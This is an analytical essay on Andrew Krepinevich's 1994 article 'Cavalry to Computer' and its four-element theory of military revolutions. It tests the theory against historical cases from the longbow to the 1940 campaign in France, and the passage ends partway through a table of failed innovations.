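# Krepinevich's "Cavalry to Computer" and the four elements of a military revolution

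## What does the article claim, and where did the idea come from?

*Cavalry to Computer* is a 1994 essay on military revolutions by the American defense analyst Andrew Krepinevich, published in the foreign-policy journal The National Interest. A military revolution is a period in which warfare changes so much that the leading weapons and doctrines of the day lose much of their value. Krepinevich counted as many as ten since the fourteenth century, from the foot soldiers who displaced armored cavalry to the nuclear missile. He argued that a revolution requires four elements: new technology, working weapons built from it in quantity, a new way of fighting with them, and armed forces reorganized to fight that way. Because the major powers tend to get new technology at about the same time, he thought that new ways of fighting and new organizations usually decide who gains.

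Krepinevich spent 21 years as a US Army officer and retired as a lieutenant colonel in 1993. Well before he wrote about military revolutions, he wrote a Harvard doctoral thesis on the army in Vietnam, subtitled "a case study in organizational failure". The four-part scheme grew out of his work in a small Pentagon office in the early 1990s, though most of its parts are older.

### Roberts and the Soviet theorists

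Historians used the phrase "military revolution" before Krepinevich did. Parker, in *The "Military Revolution," 1560-1660*, recalls that in 1937 Sir Charles Oman could dismiss the sixteenth century as "a most uninteresting period" in European military history, and nobody dared to disagree. Michael Roberts, a historian of Sweden, changed that with a lecture in Belfast in January 1955. Echevarria and Shaw (1992), in *The New Military Revolution*, summarize his argument as a chain of causes running from 1560 to 1660. The Swedish king Gustavus Adolphus combined linear formations with better firepower, and the new tactics made new strategies possible. Those strategies required large standing armies, which forced states to develop institutions to oversee and supply them. Krepinevich kept the phrase, but his definition covers only changes in warfare and does not require new state institutions, although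 he does remark that siege guns helped the French and Spanish crowns centralize power.

The more direct source is Soviet. Dima Adamsky's *The Soviet Military-Technical Revolution* reports that by the early 1970s Soviet theorists had identified two revolutions in twentieth-century warfare, one from mechanized ground and air forces and one from nuclear weapons and missiles. In the mid-1970s they announced a third, a "military-technical revolution", in which microelectronics, lasers and precision-guided weapons would let an army find and hit targets far behind the front. Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, chief of the Soviet General Staff from 1977, became its leading advocate. *Marshal Ogarkov and the New Revolution in Soviet Military Affairs* (FitzGerald, 1987) shows that he wrote in 1982 and 1985 that the new weapons were changing methods of combat, the organization of troops and systems of command.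 Ogarkov had therefore linked technology, concepts and organization before Krepinevich did.

Adamsky also reports that Soviet writers assumed both blocs would acquire the new weapons and sensors at an equal rate, so superiority would go to whichever side put the concept into practice faster and more broadly. Krepinevich makes nearly the same claim about rivals.

### From the Pentagon assessment to the article

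Andrew Marshall directed the Office of Net Assessment, a Pentagon office that dates from 1973 and compares American military power with that of rivals over the long term. In a foreword to the 2002 edition of Krepinevich's *The Military-Technical Revolution*, Marshall recalled that in the 1970s the Americans were laying the groundwork for a military revolution while Soviet officers theorized about its consequences. In late 1990 or early 1991 he asked Krepinevich, who had just joined the office, to find out whether the Soviets were right. According to Watts (2011) in *The Maturing Revolution in Military Affairs*, the hypothesis was that precision munitions, wide-area sensors and computerized command would fundamentally change the conduct of war.

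Krepinevich drew on panels of experts. Marshall said the Office of Net Assessment chose this method because it hoped to produce a shared vocabulary. In July 1992 he sent the resulting report, *The Military-Technical Revolution* (1992), to the Secretary of Defense. In his covering memo, he reported "a surprising degree of consensus" that a revolution had begun, and credited the Gulf War with a major role in creating that consensus. Agreement among panels that the office had convened is not strong evidence, and Marshall stayed cautious. In a May 1994 memo, which the Air & Space Forces Association reprinted as *Marshall at the Revolution* (2011), he still called the coming revolution "a hypothesis or conjecture".

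Marshall was more certain about what would matter if a revolution came. He concluded from the 1920s and 1930s that the forces which did well early in the next war had already developed concepts of operation, changed their organizations and trained accordingly. He wanted the United States to lead in this even more than in technology. Lawrence (2025), in *Some Thoughts on Military Revolutions*, quotes an August 1993 memo in which Marshall similarly said that the most important thing for the next few years was a more active search for long-term changes in doctrine, concepts and organization. Marshall therefore shared the emphasis in Krepinevich's article.

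The 1992 assessment already has the four elements and a definition close to the published one. Around them Krepinevich changed quite a lot:

- **The name.** The office dropped "military-technical revolution" for "revolution in military affairs" (RMA), mainly because some readers equated the revolution with advances in technology. Krepinevich himself settled on "military revolution", which matched the historians' usage and had no Soviet associations.
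- **The history.** In 1992 he identified about four past revolutions, all of them after 1800. The 1994 count of up to ten reaches back to the Hundred Years' War.
- **The logic.** In 1992 he wrote that forces must exploit all the elements to realize a revolution's possibilities fully. In 1994 he made each element a necessary condition for the large gains that mark a revolution, which is a somewhat stricter claim.

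He also revised his view of what makes a military revolution revolutionary, and his verdict on the Gulf War. Both changes affect how the definition works.

### The definition, clause by clause

"Cavalry to Computer" (1994) defines a military revolution as occurring when armed forces apply new technologies to "a significant number of military systems", so a prototype or laboratory success alone does not qualify. Armed forces must also combine the new systems with "innovative operational concepts and organizational adaptation". An operational concept is a worked-out idea of how forces will fight to reach a military aim. The combination must fundamentally alter the character and conduct of conflict by producing a dramatic increase, "often an order of magnitude or greater" (tenfold or more), in combat potential and military effectiveness, which is roughly how well forces turn their resources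 into results in war.

The tenfold figure deserves some suspicion. In 1992 it was a forecast that American capabilities might grow that much over those of the previous ten or twenty years. In 1994 it became a description of past revolutions, but Krepinevich gives no unit or calculation. His closest support for it is an Italian observer's remark that the new artillery could do in hours what used to take days. He also says that a revolution forces people to change how they define and measure effectiveness, and it isn't obvious whether the tenfold gain is meant to appear on the old measure or the new one. He says the gain is "often" tenfold, so strictly it only has to be "dramatic", which is a matter of judgment.

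The tank is a convenient way to see the four elements separately.

*Technological change* supplied a powerful and reliable internal combustion engine, and radios that could travel with moving forces. *Systems development* turned these components, which were not weapons themselves, into a tank that an army could use, and then into many tanks. The tank became robust enough to lead a rapid advance only years after its first battles. This element requires "a significant number" of systems, but not enough to equip every unit. Krepinevich pointed out in 1992 that the German army could carry out its armored doctrine without making every division a panzer division.

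*Operational innovation* meant finding a new way to use tanks once they worked. An army could spread them among the infantry to support a slow advance, or it could mass them, coordinate them with aircraft by radio, break through and keep moving. Only the second use was a new concept. *Organizational adaptation* produced the panzer division, a standing formation that combined tanks with other arms. Without such a formation, an army could not carry out the fast combined attack, because no commander would have the right units under him and the units would not have practiced working together.

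### Necessary, but not sufficient

Krepinevich calls each element "a necessary, but not a sufficient, condition" for the large gains of a military revolution. An army with the engines, the tanks and the concept but no suitable formations will therefore not get those gains. His real-world example was Britain. In the 1992 assessment, he described how Britain came out of the First World War at the forefront of mechanized warfare, with strategists such as J.F.C. Fuller and an independent tank corps for trying out ideas, but still could not make the organizational change. He added that the British were also determined not to send ground forces to fight on the Continent again, so the lack of suitable organization may have been partly the result of a strategic choice.

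The revolution happened despite Britain's failure because Germany assembled all four elements. The test therefore applies to one armed force at a time, while "military revolution" describes warfare in general. Krepinevich moves between the two without much warning, so it helps to check whose elements he is counting in each example.

Krepinevich says that no single element is sufficient for a military revolution, but he does not say whether all four together are. He writes that revolutions "comprise" the four elements, which could mean that any case with all four is a revolution. But his definition also requires that the combination change the conduct of war and greatly raise effectiveness, and having all four elements does not guarantee this. An army could buy a new weapon in quantity, write a doctrine for it, create divisions to carry out the doctrine, and then meet an enemy with a cheap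 countermeasure. Krepinevich noted in 1992 that new weapons and organizations often compare badly with existing methods when forces first test them.

I think most readers would agree that the gain is better treated as a separate, fifth test. That test should compare a force with earlier forces of the same kind, not with its current enemy. Otherwise the carrier fleets of the United States and Japan, which Krepinevich credits with tremendous gains on both sides, would fail because the two navies improved together. But while an analyst can often check the four elements before a war, the gain may remain a guess until the fighting starts. FitzSimonds and van Tol (1994) observe that the only objective benchmark of relative effectiveness is success in combat, which is unavailable during a long peace.

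FitzSimonds and van Tol, naval officers in Marshall's office, published a very similar formula in Joint Force Quarterly a few months before Krepinevich's article came out. They list three preconditions for fully realizing an RMA: technological development, doctrinal or operational innovation, and organizational adaptation. They include systems development under technology, noting that invention alone is not enough. Krepinevich's four-part version seems slightly more useful to me for analysis, but only because it makes the analyst ask separately whether a technology exists and whether forces have it in numbers.

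FitzSimonds and van Tol are also less strict. They say technological advances are only "usually" a requisite, and one of their examples is the mass conscription of revolutionary France, a social and political change. They also say a revolution will "often" require or bring about new organizations. Krepinevich claims without qualification that every element is necessary. FitzSimonds and van Tol worked in the same office as Krepinevich and cite his unpublished manuscript "The Military Revolution", so the overlap between the two formulas is not independent support for either.

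### How a revolution can take fifty years

The military revolutions Krepinevich describes are slow. He estimates that the change from wooden sailing ships to steel dreadnoughts took about half a century, and that the arrival of nuclear weapons, with their missiles, doctrine and organizations, took about fifteen years. He anticipated the objection that such slow change is just evolution. Lawrence takes that view, saying he has always believed in an "Evolution in Military Affairs".

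Krepinevich compares military revolutions to freezing water to explain how a long build-up can end in an abrupt change. Water can cool for a long time before it turns to ice at 32 degrees Fahrenheit. Military innovations can likewise accumulate for decades until, at some critical point, they invalidate the old ideas about how to fight. Armed forces must then adapt quickly or fall badly behind.

The comparison answers the objection about speed. It is less helpful for finding the critical point because, unlike military change, water has a known freezing point and a thermometer can show how close it is. In 1992 Krepinevich located the revolution in the magnitude of the change, as FitzSimonds and van Tol do, but in 1994 he located it in the *recognition*, over a fairly brief period, that the character of conflict had changed. Recognition can come long after the change, as he says of Civil War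 generals who kept to Napoleonic tactics against rifled weapons. If the change is real before the generals notice it, magnitude is the sounder criterion, and recognition better indicates when armies respond.

### The Gulf War as a test

In 1991 an American-led coalition defeated Iraq quickly and overwhelmingly, and some observers concluded that a military revolution had already occurred. Krepinevich disagreed in The National Interest. He saw impressive technology but no dramatic change in American doctrine, and no major new force structures or military organizations. The war therefore lacked two of the four elements he required for a military revolution.

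To support this, Krepinevich noted that American aircraft dropped some nine thousand laser-guided bombs on Southeast Asia during the Linebacker air operations of 1972, roughly as many as in the Gulf War. The figure is good evidence that guided bombs were not new in 1991, but weaker evidence of how well the two campaigns chose their targets or what the bombs achieved. His verdict depends mainly on the missing doctrine and organizations.

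Echevarria and Shaw looked at much the same continuities but reached the opposite conclusion, that a revolution was under way. They noted that 1950s-vintage B-52 bombers had flown alongside stealth aircraft, and that the coalition's plan of maneuver resembled Robert E. Lee's at Chancellorsville in 1863. They still saw a revolution because they used Roberts's categories of tactics, strategy, army size and social effect, and because they expected old and new methods to coexist for a long time.

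Krepinevich saw the Gulf War as a "precursor war" and compared it to the Battle of Cambrai in November 1917, where the British first used large numbers of tanks and aircraft together and tried to coordinate them by radio. Nearly five hundred tanks led the attack, which broke the German lines on a twelve-kilometer front within hours. The success surprised the senior British commanders, who had made no plans to exploit it. Tanks broke down, aircraft carried only limited bomb loads, and the radios were short-ranged and unreliable. The battle showed what the new systems might do but did not yet change how armies fought. The analogy placed the United States of 1994 in the "early 1920s".

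Krepinevich had already drawn the analogy in his 1992 assessment, but he judged the Gulf War less strictly then. He wrote that the revolution seemed to have arrived operationally, "at least in part", in the Gulf, though American forces had needed nearly six months to achieve a level of integration that realized only a fraction of their systems' potential. By 1994 he no longer held that it had partly arrived, but he still wrote that "we are in a military revolution", in its early stages. There he used "revolution" for a process still under way, whereas his definition describes a completed combination with a measurable result. By that definition, the United States of 1994 had new technology and a growing stock of new systems but had not yet undergone the revolution he forecast.

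## Do the ten historical cases fit the four-part definition?

Krepinevich's ten historical cases should meet the four-part definition that the Gulf War did not, but he never checks them against it element by element. The table sorts what he wrote in The National Interest about each case. "Not stated" means he names nothing that fits the column.

| Revolution | Dates | Technological change | Systems development | Operational innovation | Organizational adaptation |
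|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infantry | First half of the 14th century | Six-foot yew longbow (England); for the Swiss, not stated | Longbows for a large pool of yeoman archers | Archers fighting together with dismounted men-at-arms | Not stated |
| Artillery | From the 1420s | Longer barrels, cheaper iron, corned gunpowder | Siege cannon, about a third cheaper | Battering walls instead of waiting for hunger | Artillery siege trains |
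| Sail and Shot | 1494 to about 1650 | Heavy cannon, better ship design | Sailing ships with large guns | Sinking ships by gunfire instead of boarding them | Not stated |
| Fortress | 16th century | Low, thick walls with bastions | The *trace italienne* fortress, too costly to build everywhere | Static defense lasting months or years | Not stated |
| Gunpowder | 1550s to the Thirty Years' War | Muskets able to pierce plate armor at 100 meters | Muskets in place of longbows; rapid-firing artillery | Long lines of musketeers firing in turn | The Swedish combination of pike, musket, cavalry and artillery |
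| Napoleonic | Late 18th century to Napoleon | Standard calibers, interchangeable parts | Cannon half the former weight | Separate marching columns that concentrate for battle; skirmishers | The division, mass conscription, Napoleon's staff system |
| Land Warfare | Between Napoleon and the American Civil War; mature by 1914–18 | Railroads, telegraph, rifling | Rifled muskets and artillery, later repeating rifles and machine guns | Movement and supply by rail, command by telegraph, entrenchment | Not stated |
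| Naval | Mid-1800s to early 1900s | Steam, turbines, metal hulls, rifled guns, torpedoes | Ironclads, all-big-gun battleships, submarines | Submarine blockade and commerce raiding, anti-submarine warfare | Not stated |
| Interwar (mechanization, aviation, information) | The twenty years after the First World War | Better engines and aircraft, radio, radar | Armored forces, modern aircraft, carriers | Blitzkrieg, carrier aviation, amphibious warfare, strategic bombing | Panzer division, carrier battlegroup, long-range bomber force |
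| Nuclear | Mid-20th century | Nuclear weapons, ballistic missiles | Warheads on missiles, in large stockpiles | Deterrence; new warfighting doctrines, not described | US nuclear submarine force, Soviet Strategic Rocket Forces |

All four elements are well documented in the Gunpowder, Napoleonic and Interwar cases. Gunpowder is the only case where Krepinevich lists all four in a single sentence, about the armies of Gustavus Adolphus.

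Most of the gaps are in the last column, organizational adaptation. In five of the ten cases, Krepinevich names no new unit, command or institution. Some of these are arguable, because England's pool of trained archers might count as an institution, and a warship that carries guns instead of soldiers presumably needs a different crew. Still, he documents this element least, although he thinks it is one of the two that usually decide who gains. He is also stricter with the Gulf War than with the Fortress Revolution, which, as he describes it, would fail the same test.

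An element that a short article omits may still have been present, and other historians can fill some of the gaps. For the Fortress case, *Thoughts on RMAs and the Rise of the West* dates the angled bastion's appearance at the papal port of Civitavecchia to 1515. Between 1529 and 1572, the Low Countries built some forty-three kilometers of modern defenses. Besieging armies grew to as many as 40,000 men, and governments had to supply them for long periods. This was large-scale organizational change, but it took place among the besiegers, while the new walls favored the defenders.

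The Swiss are a harder problem for Krepinevich. He credits the Infantry Revolution to both Swiss pikemen and English archers, but the new weapon he names is the English longbow. Pikes were ancient, and Murray sees little difference between the Swiss pike formations and the Greek phalanxes of two thousand years earlier. Rogers (1993) writes in *The Military Revolutions of the Hundred Years' War* that Swiss halberdiers and pikemen resoundingly defeated the cavalry and infantry of the Burgundian nobility at Laupen in 1339. The Swiss fought on open ground, against superior numbers and without horsemen of their own. If that was a revolutionary gain, they made it without new technology.

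The Infantry Revolution as a whole did have a new technology, the English longbow, but the Swiss and the English were separate armies, and Krepinevich's definition requires forces to *combine* the elements. He also wavers on whether new technology is required. Immediately after calling every element necessary, he writes that advances in technology "typically" underwrite a revolution. Metz and Kievit (1995), in *Strategy and the Revolution in Military Affairs*, give an older example of a revolution without new technology. Many ancient societies had iron weapons and compound bows, but the Assyrians gained their advantage by coordinating archers, spearmen and charioteers.

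A necessary condition has to hold in every case, so one clear exception would refute the claim. Laupen comes close to being one. The five organizational gaps are weaker evidence against the claim, but they leave it unproven.

### Artillery: did the method matter, or only the guns?

Krepinevich takes most of his medieval history from Rogers. He credits Rogers by name for the Infantry Revolution and follows him closely on the Artillery Revolution, even using the same French spending figures and two Italian quotations. Rogers gives much more technical detail, some of which counts against the four-part definition.

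Rogers thinks the most important change was probably the longer barrel. In 1400 the barrel of a large cannon was about 1 to 1.5 times as long as the ball was wide, and by 1430 it was at least 3 times as long. A longer barrel gave the burning powder more time to push the ball, so the ball left faster. Because the ball's energy rose with the square of its speed, each hit on a wall was much more destructive.

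Longer barrels also sped up loading. With the old short guns, the crew had to wedge the ball in place with soft wood, seal it with wet mud and straw, and let the mud dry. This was so slow that when one gunner managed three shots in a day, people thought he must be in league with the devil, and he had to make a pilgrimage from Metz to Rome. A longer barrel worked well enough even if some gas escaped around the ball, so crews could leave out the mud.

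Meanwhile, smelters began adding limestone to the furnace, which left less iron in the slag. Together with more routine manufacture, this cut the price of cannon by about a third. Powder makers learned to mix their ingredients wet and then dry them into grains, a process called corning. Flame could spread between the grains, so the charge burned much faster. Some gunners claimed corned powder was three times as strong as the old kind.

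Guns began to change sieges in the 1420s. Rouen had withstood large English guns for nearly six months in 1418–19 and surrendered because of hunger. From 1423, French chroniclers began to report garrisons surrendering because guns had made their positions indefensible. Some towns still held out, Guise for over a year from January 1424 and Harfleur for more than three months in 1440. By 1449, a seventeen-day bombardment was enough to take Harfleur.

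The Artillery Revolution therefore had new technology and new systems, but the evidence for the other two elements is weaker. Krepinevich writes that armies formed siege trains "to cement the revolution", which suggests that the new organization came after the gain in military effectiveness and was not a condition for it. On operational innovation, Rogers considered whether better siege methods, such as digging covered trenches toward the walls, explained the rapid French victories of 1450. He decided that they contributed but could not be the main cause, because an account written in 1416–17 already describes much the same methods at Harfleur, and sieges went on ending in starvation for years after that. He therefore looked for the cause in the guns.

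Besiegers arguably found a new way to use cannon, but it seems a stretch to treat this as a separate intellectual achievement, at least on the scale of blitzkrieg or linear tactics. At Berwick in 1333 the English fired into the town and destroyed houses and churches, and a century later gunners were breaching the walls. Aiming at the walls was obvious once the guns could break them.

### Napoleon: a good fit, with politics left over

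The Napoleonic case fits the definition much better, because the new concept and the new organization clearly depended on each other. Each division was self-sufficient, so a commander could send several down separate roads and bring them together for battle. Better roads and maps made the timing easier, and artillery at half the old weight needed fewer horses and men to keep up. Krepinevich credits Napoleon with integrating these changes, and says the other major European armies needed at least a decade before they could compete.

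The technological element is less certain. Krepinevich attributes the standardized, lighter guns to the emerging Industrial Revolution, but Murray thinks the French and Industrial Revolutions had little direct effect on each other on the battlefields of this period. Murray's view makes it harder to present the case as driven by new industry, though the guns may still have been better.

Mass conscription is harder to fit to the definition. The *levée en masse*, the call-up that followed the French Revolution, gave France much larger armies. Krepinevich argues that men fought more willingly for the nation than for the crown. Officers could trust them to skirmish and aim individually, and commanders could attack with less regard for losses. The armies were also large enough to surround a fortress and keep advancing with the rest of their troops, which largely canceled the advantage of *trace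 italienne* fortresses.

None of the four elements describes a political revolution. The table puts conscription under organizational adaptation, which is the closest heading, but a new kind of army division differs greatly from a new relationship between citizens and the state. According to Metz and Kievit, France adopted the *levée* because powerful enemies surrounded it, and it could not match their traditional armies or make peace with monarchies that rejected its ideology. The French army had all four elements, but a good part of its gain came from the political revolution they leave out.

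### Preveza, rifled muskets and some missing defeats

Krepinevich's account of the Revolution of Sail and Shot names the wrong winner of the Battle of Preveza. He writes that the "death knell" for the galley sounded there, when Venetian galleasses (large oared ships with heavy guns) won an overwhelming victory over Turkish galleys. Royal Collection Trust's *The battle of Préveza, 1538* records a Turkish victory by Hayreddin Barbarossa over the Holy League, an alliance that included Venice and fought under the Genoese admiral Andrea Doria.

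Venice had no such galleasses in 1538 either. Candiani's *From Lepanto to Lemnos* dates the first ones to the 1560s and their first battle to Lepanto in 1571, thirty-three years after Preveza. Six galleasses helped decide Lepanto, mainly because the Ottoman commander attacked recklessly into their fire. The next year a more careful Ottoman admiral kept away from them, since they were slow and needed towing when the wind dropped.

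Mediterranean navies went back to galleys after large sailing ships performed poorly at Zonchio in 1499, and the revival lasted for most of the sixteenth century. Each galley could carry one truly heavy gun, so Krepinevich is also wrong that galleys could not mount heavy cannon. The galleasses at Lepanto had ten to fourteen heavy guns each, but they also used oars, so the battle was not a victory of sail over oar. His broader claim that the warship had become an artillery platform by 1650 may well be right, but Lepanto does not mark the turning point, as he says it does.

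The problem with his account of the Land Warfare Revolution is more debatable. He says rifled muskets invalidated Napoleonic tactics in the American Civil War. Historians such as Earl Hess dispute this. Hess argues that infantry still did most of its firing at short range, where the rifle's longer reach made little difference. If he is right, rifling was not a major cause of change in infantry combat, at least in that war. Railroads and the telegraph would still be part of the revolution, and Krepinevich's evidence for those is better.

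Even if rifles did change the battlefield, the gain is hard to measure. Metz and Kievit point out that rifles made infantry more effective against other branches of the army, but infantry could not win decisively against opponents with the same weapons. Individual battles then decided less, so fighting them became less useful to the commander even though the weapon was more effective.

Krepinevich also omits some unfavorable results. For the Gunpowder Revolution, he lists five Swedish successes, from the first battle of Breitenfeld to Jankov, but not the defeat at Nördlingen in 1634. In *Inevitable Evolutions*, Leonard (2001) repeats the historian Geoffrey Parker's question of why a tactically conservative Spanish army destroyed the reformed Swedish one there. One defeat doesn't refute a general gain in effectiveness, but it is relevant to judging the "stunning success" Krepinevich describes.

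Krepinevich treats the Flemish army at Courtrai in 1302 as an early example of a small state exploiting the Infantry Revolution. Rogers warns against making too much of that victory, which depended on swampy ground and French mistakes. The French beat the Flemings on different terrain in 1304 and 1328.

### Why the count varies

Krepinevich's count of "as many as ten" revolutions depends partly on how he groups the cases. The Interwar entry contains three revolutions, in mechanization, aviation and information. Counting them separately would make twelve, but the information revolution would then have its own technology (radio and radar) and no new formation, because the new formations he names are for tanks, carriers and bombers.

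For the early modern period, Krepinevich seems to have dealt with a disagreement among historians by including all the changes they had proposed as the military revolution. As Leonard explains, Michael Roberts put the tactical reforms of Maurice of Nassau and Gustavus Adolphus at the center, while Parker thought the artillery fortress drove the change. Rogers proposed a series of revolutions, each reversing an imbalance created by the last. Krepinevich lists infantry, artillery, fortresses and linear gunpowder tactics as separate revolutions, which is close to Rogers's series. *The Military Revolution from a Medieval Perspective* suggests why historians disagree: infantry, firearms and siege techniques matter most from a purely military point of view, but the ranking may change when the subject is European society.

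Knox (2001), in *The dynamics of military revolution, 1300-2050*, and his co-author Williamson Murray use two categories. They reserve "military revolution" for upheavals that change states and societies as well as armies, and use "revolution in military affairs" for smaller clusters of change inside the military. According to Modern War Institute's *On the Precipice of a New Era of Warfare*, they count five military revolutions:

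- the creation of the modern state and its military institutions in the seventeenth century
- the French Revolution
- the Industrial Revolution
- the First World War, which combined the previous three
- nuclear weapons and ballistic missiles

Under this scheme, most of Krepinevich's ten cases would be revolutions in military affairs (RMAs). Rogers wrote the same book's chapter on England's "fourteenth-century RMA", though in 1993 he had insisted that the Infantry Revolution was a military revolution in its own right.

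The larger categories also change. In his later essay Murray still counts five, which he calls "military-social revolutions", but the first begins in the fifteenth century and the fifth centers on science, information technology and communications. He counts gunpowder artillery as the first RMA and treats the longbow as a marginal improvement, which would remove the Infantry Revolution from Krepinevich's list.

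The futurists Alvin and Heidi Toffler recognized only two military revolutions, one agricultural and one industrial, while Krepinevich counted ten. Metz and Kievit say that both counts can be right if there are "major" revolutions, which include deep social and economic change, and "minor" ones within them. This explains the different totals but fits particular cases less well. Metz and Kievit expect a minor revolution to take less than a decade, while Krepinevich's Naval Revolution took about fifty years.

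### Description and explanation

In the same 1995 study, Metz and Kievit complained that RMA writers had mostly defined and described military revolutions without producing a mature theory of them. They wanted hypotheses that others could test. They partly exempted Krepinevich, one of the few who had tried to put the current revolution in a broader theoretical and historical context.

The seven lessons that Krepinevich draws from his cases only partly justify the exception. Several are warnings against assuming too much. A revolution need not follow a war or raise the cost of armed forces, and it often uses technology from civilian industry. These warnings are useful to a planner, and a few examples are enough to support them. But a planner can't use them to predict when a revolution will be cheap or which civilian technology will matter.

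Some of Krepinevich's other lessons can be tested. He argues that the advantage from a revolution has lasted for less time since Napoleon, which historians could check against later cases. He also thinks the American and Japanese navies made better use of carrier aviation than Britain's partly because they had a narrower focus. The United States and Japan each prepared for a Pacific war against the other, while Britain had to plan for a European war, small imperial wars and a war with Japan. If he is right, forces with one clear opponent should adapt faster than forces with several.

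Krepinevich is vaguer about timing. He says that the speed of a revolution depends on the four elements, the level of international competition and the competitors' strategies, but not how much each matters or how they interact. Metz and Kievit hypothesize about where a revolution is likely to start, which in modern times is usually in a state that has suffered defeat or fears it is falling behind. They cite Germany after 1918, which could not expect to reach its aims without a war or to win one with the forces it had. Their hypothesis gives a reason for an army to look for new concepts and organizations, which Krepinevich's four elements do not.

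## Do new concepts and organizations decide who benefits?

Krepinevich argues that in a military revolution, major armed forces all get access to the new technology fairly quickly, but their results differ widely. He says those that do badly have usually failed to create new operational concepts and build new organizations. If he is right, a government should worry less about inventing things first and more about how its forces would use them.

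The claim is the first of seven lessons he lists in The National Interest:

1. New technology only makes a revolution possible. Forces need new concepts and organizations to realize its potential.
2. The advantage from a revolution lasts for less and less time.
3. Countries differ in aims, strategic culture and resources, so some can compete by specializing.
4. A revolution does not need a war to confirm it.
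5. Some armed forces miss a revolution even after a war has displayed it. Having one clear enemy makes it easier to adapt.
6. The technology often comes from civilian industry, and a smaller economy is not an absolute barrier to competing.
7. A revolution need not make armed forces much more expensive.

The reasoning behind the first lesson works like a controlled comparison. If two armies have the same weapons and one wins easily, the weapons can't explain the result. But wealth, geography, domestic politics or luck still could, so the argument depends on how closely the rivals matched in each case. Some of Krepinevich's examples for his other lessons count against the first.

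### France in 1940

Krepinevich's main evidence is the German victory over France. He writes that British and French armored forces were roughly equal to Germany's in size and quality, and that both sides had modern aircraft and radios. Germany still won in six weeks. He attributes the victory primarily to "intellectual breakthroughs" that led to new operational concepts, and to an organization flexible enough to exploit them.

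Other writers agree that better tanks do not explain Germany's victory. Hundley (1999), in *Past Revolutions, Future Transformations*, a study for the research institute RAND, says that the French had more and better tanks. The French spread their tanks across the army to support the infantry, while the Germans concentrated theirs in a few panzer divisions. But France also had several armored divisions by May 1940, so the difference was one of degree.

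The two sides were less evenly matched in radio. A 2006 HistoryNet review of a book by Karl-Heinz Frieser, a German colonel and military historian, reports that the German army had at least twelve times as many trained radio operators as the French. German units typically acted on orders within minutes, while the French usually took at least two or three days to act. When General Weygand took over the French command, his headquarters had a single telephone, and the switchboard operator went to lunch from noon to two. Both armies had radio, but only the German army had built it into a working system on a large scale.

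Frieser's main challenge to the usual account is his argument in *Blitzkrieg-Legende* (2022, first published in 1995) that Germany did not plan the campaign as a blitzkrieg. Its leaders expected the fighting to last for years, as in the First World War, and planned the economy accordingly. According to HistoryNet's summary of the book, Germans hardly ever used the word "blitzkrieg", and never as the name of a precise doctrine. The word caught on afterwards as an explanation for a victory that had astonished both sides. The armored thrust through the Ardennes forest was a gamble, and it succeeded partly because commanders exceeded their orders. Rommel, for example, switched off his radios during one night advance so that his superiors could not recall him.

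Newland, in *The Germans and the Exercise of Military Power*, reads Frieser as finding no revolutionary doctrine. In Newland's summary, the Germans fought their traditional war of movement, improved it with tanks and aircraft, and profited from Allied mistakes. The HistoryNet reviewer was less persuaded, remarking that Frieser's description of a fast, daring campaign that bewildered the enemy "kind of sounds like blitzkrieg to me".

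The German army seems to have fought in a new way before it had largely agreed on a doctrine for doing so. Krepinevich says that the German military had identified the right concept between the wars, but in his fourth lesson he admits that much of the army needed the war to convince it. Hundley adds that members of the German high command doubted the idea until General Guderian broke through at Sedan in mid-May. The panzer divisions and the habits of command existed before the campaign, when only a minority accepted the concept. The case is therefore better evidence for the importance of organization than for that of new concepts. It is also a single campaign in which chance played a large part, and the same two armies might not have produced the same result again.

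The political scientist Stephen Biddle argues more broadly for continuity in *Military Power* (2004). He thinks armies had worked out the essential methods of modern battle by 1918: cover, dispersion, suppressive fire, independent movement by small units, and close cooperation between arms. He argues that forces that master these methods do well with old or new weapons. Overy (2024), in *Military Innovation on the Global Stage*, similarly says that German air and tank warfare came from First World War lessons that every combatant could have learned.

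Biddle agrees with Krepinevich that how a force uses its weapons matters more than which weapons it owns. They disagree about whether it has to use them in new ways. If Biddle is right, an army might gain more by training thoroughly in known methods than by looking for the next revolution.

### Who keeps the advantage?

Krepinevich's naval examples fit his claim less well. In the 1840s and 1850s the French navy led in steam propulsion and then began building the first seagoing fleet of ironclads. The British were reluctant to change their ship designs so radically, but they soon overtook France. Krepinevich credits Britain's economic strength, a financial system that could draw on it, and an ability to concentrate on the navy that France, as a continental power, lacked. None of these is an operational concept or a new military organization.

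Britain's own lead later proved brief, which shows that a dominant navy can lose ground by innovating even when the new ship works. In 1906 Britain launched HMS *Dreadnought*, a battleship armed entirely with big guns, and other navies quickly built their own. Admiral Tirpitz, who directed Germany's naval buildup, worried about the years until 1910, when German construction began to offset the British advantage. Cooper (1994), in *Another View of the Revolution in Military Affairs*, argues that *Dreadnought* essentially restarted the competition and wiped out the value of Britain's large investment in earlier ships.

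Japan is a better example for Krepinevich. Its navy built first-rate carrier aviation even though the country's gross national product was less than 20 percent of America's, and perhaps closer to 10 percent. The navy used these forces to devastating effect in the first months of the Pacific war. But Krepinevich concedes that Japan could not keep this up indefinitely against "a wealthier, equally determined rival". Germany had a similar experience on land. The Soviet Union, Britain and the United States caught up with its methods within a few years, and by the end of the war, as Overy points out, they had far more tanks and aircraft.

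These cases suggest that concepts and organization often decide who gains an advantage first, and that resources decide who keeps it. Japan and Germany fit this pattern well, but *Dreadnought* does not, because the richest navy moved first. An early advantage can still matter more than resources, as in 1940, when France lost the war before it could adapt. Resources help the slower side only if it survives long enough to use them, as the Soviet Union did despite enormous losses.

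Wealth is also only one way to cancel an advantage. Gray (2006), in *Recognizing and Understanding Revolutionary Change in Warfare*, argues that every revolutionary change sets off a search for antidotes, which eventually succeeds. Krepinevich also expects competitors to "copy or offset" an advantage. But Gray includes political antidotes, and insists that a war's political context determines what military superiority is worth. Germany's victory in 1940, for example, did not make Britain give up. Krepinevich could fairly reply that he set out to explain military effectiveness and not the outcome of whole wars, but then the force that "benefits" in his sense may still lose the war.

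### How promising ideas fail

Successful revolutions can't show how often new concepts and organizations make the difference, because failures might have had them too. Hundley thinks there have probably been as many failed revolutions as successful ones. He identifies seven obstacles, with examples:

| What was missing | Example | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A practical device | Nuclear-powered aircraft, 1950s | The engine was too heavy |
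| A usable system | Electromagnetic gun, 1970s and early 1980s | Barrel parts wore out, sometimes after every shot |
| Any workable concept | French machine guns, 1870 | The French placed them with the field artillery, where Prussian guns outranged them |
| A complete concept | British carriers, 1939 | Crews stowed all aircraft below deck, so a ship carried 24–30, against 80–100 on American and Japanese carriers |
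| A concept that officers would accept | British machine guns before 1914 | Officers associated them with colonial wars and thought them unsuitable for Europe |
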